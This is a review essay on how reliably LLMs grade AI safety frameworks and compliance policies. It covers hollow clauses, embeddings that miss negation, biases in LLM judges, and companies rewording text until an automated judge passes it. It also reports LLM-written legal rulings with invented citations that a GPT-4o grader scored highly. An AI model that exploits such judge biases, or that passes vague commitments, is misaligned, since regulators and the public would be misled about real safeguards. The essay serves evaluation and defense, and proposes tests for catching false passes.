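*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) used LLMs to compare AI safety documents from governments and international bodies. ChatGPT-5.2 first sorted the activities in each document into 15 categories, such as safety evaluation and data quality. Five other models then summarized and compared the documents in pairs, and scored their similarity in each category from 0 to 5. Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs by hand.

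On average, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points, which is a large error on a scale from 0 to 5. If the researchers' scores were spread evenly across that scale, a program that always answered 3 would be off by 1.5 points on average.

Semitsu and colleagues report high agreement among the researchers, with a standard deviation generally of 1 or less in each category. The standard deviation isn't directly comparable with the models' error. For example, three people who choose 2, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1 but differ from each other by 1.3 points on average. The researchers also saw ready-made summaries and comparisons, which probably brought their scores closer together.

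The choice of model made more difference than the choice of researcher. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.43 or 0.70 points, depending on the researcher, while switching researchers changed a model's error by at most about 0.3 points. But the study is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would grade a safety framework, because all five models were open-weight, several were small, and they judged similarity rather than whether a policy meets a requirement.

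*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used several LLM agents to score how complete the documentation of AI models is, at a cost of less than $3 for 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, but SaferAI gave xAI's and Microsoft's safety frameworks 16% and 18%. The two projects graded different documents against different criteria, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong, but a high completeness score shouldn't be read as a sign of strong commitments. The agents settled on scores by consensus, and their agreement, like that among the LLMs in *PrivAudit*, can't replace a human baseline.

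The best models in the AI Act benchmark were off by less than half a grade on a five-grade scale, but they were given a short excerpt and the article that applied to it. A current model could probably reproduce most of METR's table, because LLMs did well at finding passages on a given subject in privacy policies. Its ability to tell 25% from 50% on the SaferAI scale is much less certain, and there is no human baseline to show how well a second expert would do.

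### What makes these documents hard to grade

Undefined thresholds are one reason these frameworks are hard to grade. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at a substantial speedup in AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". A judge can tell that both versions contain a threshold. But it can't assess whether the newer one is adequate, because the company has not specified which years count as historical or how much acceleration is substantial.

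A company's commitments can also be spread across several documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded only the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. They also left out model cards and research papers, because these may describe something a company did once rather than a lasting commitment. This is a sensible rule for comparing companies, but a regulator who used it could fail a company for omitting something it promises elsewhere. A judge given several documents, however, has to work out which one prevails if they conflict.

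Revisions quickly make an answer key out of date. xAI and Google DeepMind both changed their frameworks during the SaferAI assessment. xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. Under the August version, it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The researchers rescored what had changed but seem to have missed at least one passage. In their summary, they still praise Google DeepMind for naming three safety councils, but in their discussion they report that version 3.0 no longer names them and that the score fell as a result. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a policy that the company has since replaced with one that drops its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

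There are also very few frameworks to test a judge on. The 780 SaferAI scores come from only 12 documents, so a judge that misunderstands one company's terminology could repeat the mistake across dozens of criteria. About 42% of the scores are 0%, and only about 7% are 75% or higher. If 75% counted as "met", a program that always answered "not met" would be about 93% accurate.

The problem is worse for single criteria. Only Anthropic and G42 scored 75% or more for external auditors, so a test on these 12 frameworks would show almost nothing about whether a judge can recognize a good audit clause. Researchers could write artificial frameworks to get more examples, as *AIReg-Bench* did for technical documentation, but they would run the same risk of making the failures too easy to spot. SaferAI's scores and the reasons for them are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

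### Criteria that a grader can apply

Some of the disagreement comes from the criteria rather than the documents. One SaferAI criterion is that a company has "a strong tone from the top", and two graders could reasonably differ about what counts as strong.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) leaves less to the grader's judgment. It is a standard for the reports that companies publish about individual models, and it covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts and turned the standard into a list of questions such as "Does the report state the number of evaluation items?", which a grader can answer by finding the number in the report. The list has one set of questions for tests where people graded the model's answers and another for tests where a different model did, so the grader doesn't have to decide whether a missing detail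 was relevant.

The criterion on external auditors could be split the same way. The answers below are based on the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from the two frameworks.

| Question | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders test or review anything? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they review whether the company follows its framework? | Yes | No |
| Does the framework state how often? | Yes, about once a year | No |
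| Does the framework state what access they get? | No | No |

These questions distinguish the two companies more clearly than the scores of 75% and 50% do, and a grader who disagreed would have to dispute a particular answer. An LLM judge could support each "yes" with a quotation. Someone still has to decide how much each question counts and whether a yearly review by people with little access is worth much.

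STREAM still requires some judgment. One of its questions is whether a report describes the methods for drawing out a model's abilities "in sufficient detail", which is as open to dispute as anything on the SaferAI list. STREAM also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could answer every question and still have run a poor test.

Two of its questions would also be useful for assessments of frameworks. The report should state how closely the graders agreed if they were people, and whether anyone compared the grades with those of people or other models if the grader was a model. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute publishes a figure for how closely its graders agreed, and a company that used an LLM to grade safety frameworks today would have no published comparison to cite.

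## Wording that passes a check without committing to anything

Google's clause about engaging outsiders "where appropriate" uses *non-committal wording*, which repeats a requirement's vocabulary without binding anyone to meet it. A judge that can't tell such a *hollow clause* from a real commitment will pass policies that should fail.

### Five invented clauses

The requirement from the opening example, in its short form, is "An independent external evaluator must evaluate the model before release". The five clauses below are invented, and only the one about an outside laboratory meets the requirement. The scores are word-overlap cosines with the same weights as before. The new words "may" and "need" weigh 1, and "appropriate" and "aim" weigh 3. The program discards "not" along with other very common words.

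| Invented clause | Type | Meets the requirement? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not launch any system until an outside laboratory with no ties to the company has tested it." | Full commitment in different words | Yes | 0.00 |
| "We aim for independent external evaluation of the model before release." | Aspiration | No | 0.86 |
| "An independent external evaluator may, where appropriate, evaluate the model before release." | Hedged | No | 0.93 |
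| "An independent external evaluator need not evaluate the model before release." | Negation | No | 0.99 |
| "An independent external evaluator must evaluate the model before release." (Twenty pages later: "Section 3 does not apply to urgent launches.") | Commitment cancelled elsewhere | No | 1.00 |

For the hedged clause, the calculation is:

cosine = 71 / (√72 × √81) = 0.93

The words it shares with the requirement contribute 71, and "may" and "appropriate" raise the clause's own total to 81.

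The score doesn't measure commitment. The only real commitment scores lowest, so any threshold low enough to pass it would also pass the other four. A real commitment can also score high, since one that copied the requirement word for word would score 1.00.

The 1.00 in the last row is the score of the main sentence alone. The exception scores 0 because it shares no weighted word with the requirement, so a program that searches for related passages by word overlap would not find it. Appendix 3.5 does not allow an exception for urgency.

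### How embeddings handle "not" and "may"

An embedding matcher would probably give the outside-laboratory clause a much higher score, because it can match "outside laboratory" with "external evaluator", but it may not give the hollow clauses lower scores. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight scored it as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated as almost equivalent. The ninth gave both the same score.

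Across a larger set of sentences, the models scored close paraphrases above negations 77% of the time. With looser paraphrases, they scored the negation higher slightly more than half the time. Policies rarely paraphrase a legal requirement closely, so the second result is probably the better guide.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) tested other changes of meaning and found that negation misled embedding models in 29% of cases and swapping who does what to whom misled them in 21%. Such a swap could change "an outsider tests the company" to "the company tests an outsider."

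There is less evidence on modal verbs such as "may" and "must". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives one example, an official notice that extra funding "may be available". The notice and a version with "may very well be available" had a similarity of 0.96. When the researchers negated one of the two, the similarity rose to 0.98.

Retraining helps with negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started with a model that gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81. Training it on negated and hedged sentences lowered the similarity to 0.39 and raised the model's average score on four negation benchmarks from 32 to 54. But its score on a set of search tasks fell from 43 to 36, which is a drawback for a tool that has to find the relevant passage first.

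Their training would also be wrong for compliance checks in one respect. They taught the model that "I will probably go to school" is close in meaning to "I will go to school", and that "I will not go to school" is far from both. That suits general use, but a compliance check has to distinguish "will" from "will probably".

The embeddings may already contain the information about negation. Cao improved the results without retraining by giving more weight to the parts of each embedding that respond to negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) similarly reports that in models that match images with text, the embeddings encode "not" but the similarity score does not use it. A classifier trained on labeled clauses might therefore do better than a cosine threshold.

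### What sways an LLM judge

Modal verbs can mislead an LLM judge despite its instructions about what counts as a commitment. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation. GPT-4o answered yes 2% of the time for everyday statements that contained no duty, and 98% of the time when the researchers added words such as "must" or "should". Negated forms such as "must not" had the same effect. Across six models, the rate with the added words ranged from 54% to 98%.

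People were also influenced, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating of the everyday statements rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9. Some of this increase is reasonable, because "you must carry an umbrella" has the form of an obligation even if nobody is bound by it. GPT-4o also made the opposite error, which is harder to defend. When statements about actual duties contained no word like "must", it classified only 6% of them as obligations. A judge that makes this error might fail the outside-laboratory clause, which has no "must" in it. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the models worked examples with reasoning.

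Another way to test a judge is to reverse the text or the criterion and check whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often fail to update their verdicts reliably. A simple classifier could also partly predict the verdicts from the criteria alone. Either finding would be worrying in a judge that has to tell "must" from "need not".

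LLM judges can also favor professional formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLMs pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with headings, lists and the like. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time, and the fifth model, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

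The effect of length depends on the model. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed no preference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a measure of the bias towards padded answers was 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for stronger ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five newer LLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and all five penalized padding. Padding a safety framework may therefore lower the grade it gets from a current judge.

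Tone still affects the newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and in other tests padded them. These changes lowered the five models' accuracy on factual questions from 94–98% to 77–84%. Companies seldom write angry policies, however, and confident wording can have a different effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that words of certainty and doubt both shifted verdicts, but words of certainty in a wrong answer made judges choose the right answer more often.

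LLMs can also be less susceptible to irrelevant cues than people. In the legal cases in *Judge AI* (2026), sympathy that had no legal relevance swayed human judges but not the LLMs.

In most of these tests, the judge compares two chatbot answers, whereas a compliance judge grades one document against a requirement. The results show which features to vary when testing compliance judges, but not how often such a judge would pass a clause that commits to nothing.

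### Rulings that looked authentic

More relevant evidence comes from an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs take the exam under the same time limits as human candidates. In the practical part, each model wrote a ruling on a case. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and any fundamental error meant failure.

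The official exam jury graded the rulings. GPT-4o then graded them separately, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

| Model that wrote the ruling | Total, jury | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, jury (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

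Some of the rulings looked authentic at first even to the jury, but on closer reading it found citations of articles that don't exist and real provisions applied to the wrong points. GPT-4.1 based its ruling on a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

Almost all the disagreement between GPT-4o and the jury was about substance. They roughly agreed about language, which was worth only 10 points. The jury gave the three rulings 7, 7 and 3 for language, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8. GPT-4o also failed to distinguish a weak ruling from a hopeless one, since its totals for the two were only 5 points apart, while the jury's differed by 29.

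Three rulings judged by one model are too few to estimate an error rate, and that model, GPT-4o, is old. But lack of information doesn't explain the result, because the correct analysis was in the prompt. GPT-4o was also too lenient on *AIReg-Bench*, but by about half a grade on a five-grade scale, compared with 51 to 77 points out of 100 on the rulings. This may be because the benchmark's documents usually disclosed their own faults, while the rulings presented bad law as good law.

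### Honest vagueness and text written for the judge

Companies write vaguely even when no automated judge is involved. A developer may not yet know what kind of outside expert next year's model will need. Its lawyers might also prefer "may" to "will" because the developer could be fined under California's SB 53 for breaking its own framework.

Corporate reports have similar problems. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that passages about AI in US company filings became about six times as common from 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, while passages describing actual use became only three times as common. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of climate reporting by 828 US companies, found disclosure styles so similar that the companies were probably copying one another. Neither result shows an intention to mislead, since a vague clause can spread because legal departments start from competitors'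 documents.

According to the survey *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), trained models identify climate topics almost perfectly but struggle to tell vague commitments from specific ones. Researchers also have no dataset of verified greenwashing (misleading environmental claims) to test the models on.

A company that knows which model will judge its policy can run a draft through that model and reword it until it passes, without changing what the company does. The final text might contain the same words as a policy that was vague without being written to pass, and the correct verdict would be the same for both. But the judge will be wrong more often on policies revised this way, because the company selects wording that the judge gets wrong.

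Suppose a judge passes 10% of clauses that commit a company to nothing, and each new wording gets an independent chance. A company that tries ten wordings has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of finding one that passes, and with 20 wordings the chance is 88%. Real rewordings aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a false-pass rate measured on ordinary policies can be far too low for policies that companies have revised to pass the judge.

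Publishing the judge makes this easier, because the company can do all the revising in private. There is evidence that companies respond to published criteria. Many investors use software to read company filings, and in 2011 two researchers published a list of negative finance words that such software came to use. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies whose filings had many machine readers afterwards reduced their use of the listed words relative to similar words in an older, general dictionary. (This Cao is not the one who tested embeddings.)

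The effect was modest. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of machine downloads was associated with a 0.1 percentage point drop in the listed words as a share of all words. But the comparison with the older dictionary is fairly convincing evidence that companies were writing for the software, because they had no other obvious reason to avoid one set of negative words and not the other.

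In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) took climate disclosures from 100 European companies that were not on a list of environmental leaders and had GPT-4o mini reword them to look better. The same model then acted as the judge, grading the original and reworded versions from 1 to 5. The rewording instructions named several of the qualities the judge looked for, such as specificity and clarity, but the researchers did not revise the texts in response to the grades.

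| Version | Average grade | Distance from the leaders' grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 |
| Reworded, same facts and length | 3.20 | 0.11 |
| Reworded, same facts | 3.52 | 0.03 |
| Reworded freely | 3.59 | 0.02 |

The last column measures how far apart the two groups' grades were overall. An average gain of about half a point was enough to make the weaker companies' grades look much like the leaders'. The model did not always keep to the facts when instructed to, so invented content may explain part of the gain. However, no disclosure rose from 1 to 4, and comparing disclosures in pairs kept the two groups further apart than grading them individually. Presentation alone can affect AI judges, and *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) treats deliberately exploiting this as a threat to AI-based peer review.

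Keeping the judge secret also has drawbacks. A company that can't check its draft may miss a real gap it would have fixed, and it can't easily contest a verdict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), which describes a standardized LLM grader, warns that users may learn to optimize for such a system and recommends regular reviews of the criteria and human spot checks. A regulator could publish the requirements and the reasons for each verdict but keep the exact prompt and the test clauses private. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection that would give.

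*PReMISE* (2026) lists warning signs that a text is exploiting a grading rubric, such as elaborate formatting with thin content and vagueness that avoids any verifiable claim. An honest company could also write vaguely out of caution, so a judge should use these signs to decide what needs a closer look, not to accuse the company of cheating.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

One safeguard is to split the requirement into an actor, an action, a condition and a deadline, and to ask about each separately. In the example, the judge would look for an independent outsider, an evaluation of the model, no unapproved conditions, and completion before release. The hedged clause fails on its condition, but the aspiration passes all four questions because it names the right actor, action and deadline and adds no condition. The judge therefore also needs to ask whether the text obliges the company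 to make this happen, which would also lead it to reject the "need not" wording.

The evidence for splitting is mixed. The program that Amaral and colleagues built for data processing contracts compared clauses part by part, and 20% of its passes were still false. GPT-4o graded the Polish rulings on eight separate criteria and missed their main faults. But in the same study, its accuracy averaged 97.7% on narrow yes-or-no questions about 101 real appeals, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. Some of these questions were easy, and some had the same answer in almost every case. Splitting probably helps when each part is a matter of fact, and helps less when a part is a broad judgment such as "correct use of the law".

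Lukassen and colleagues tested splitting a judgment into one question per criterion on eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. Splitting reduced the average bias in only one model. But their criteria were general qualities such as helpfulness. They also averaged the answers, so a good score on one criterion could offset a bad one, whereas a compliance check should require a policy to meet every part of the standard.

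That rule makes false fails more likely. If a judge answers each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail a full commitment about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). A person would need to review the fails as well as the passes.

Requiring a quotation for each part guards against invented evidence, but in the privacy policy study by Aryal and colleagues, most of the sentences that LLMs cited were real even when the verdicts were wrong. Quotations do little to catch hollow clauses, because a judge can accurately quote the actor, the action and the deadline from the hedged clause. They are more useful if the judge must also quote the words that bind the company. In the hedged clause, the only candidate is "may", which a reviewer can quickly reject. Whether this reduces false passes is untested.

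A judge needs the whole document to catch exceptions. LLMs did much better on contract sentences when Hassani and colleagues added the surrounding paragraph, but an exception can be 20 pages away. Legal texts also rely on cross-references. Hassani and colleagues give the example of a health privacy provision that allows disclosure only if the recipient meets the requirements in "subsection (3)", which a judge can't assess without seeing that subsection. They warn that summarizing long documents can lose details on which a legal conclusion depends.

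A model may not use the whole text even when all of it is in the prompt. In the same privacy policy study, most of the real contradictions turned up with only one combination of model and prompt. It may help to search separately for every passage that limits a given commitment, and to repeat the search with different models. None of the studies discussed here planted exceptions in policies to measure how many a judge finds.

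The most informative safeguard is to add known hollow clauses to real policies and count how many the judge passes. *AIReg-Bench* is the nearest existing test, but its documents usually state their planned breaches openly. A hollow-clause test would hide them in the wording:

1. For each requirement, write a full commitment and several hollow versions that differ from it in one respect, such as a modal verb, a condition or an exception in another section.
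2. Have lawyers label the clauses without knowing which are which, and drop those on which they disagree.
3. Place each clause in a full policy, remove any other passage that would settle the question, and run the judge.
4. Report the false-pass rate for each type of hollow clause, and the false-fail rate for the full commitments.

The false-fail rate is necessary because, without it, a judge that fails everything would look perfect. The lawyers' first labels also provide a human baseline if they are recorded before anyone drops a clause. That baseline matters because even the Polish jury was impressed at first.

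The test can be small. If a judge rejects all of 59 hollow clauses of one type, its false-pass rate for that type is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it passes 6 of 60, the estimated rate is 10%, with a range of about 5% to 20%. These figures assume the clauses are independent, so 60 small variations on one sentence would not be enough. The clauses should also stay private and change regularly, or model developers and companies could prepare for them.

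A judge that rejects every clause in the test could still pass one that a company has revised 20 times. Some of the test clauses should therefore come from people who were allowed to try drafts on the judge and revise them, and the false-pass rate for those clauses should be reported separately.
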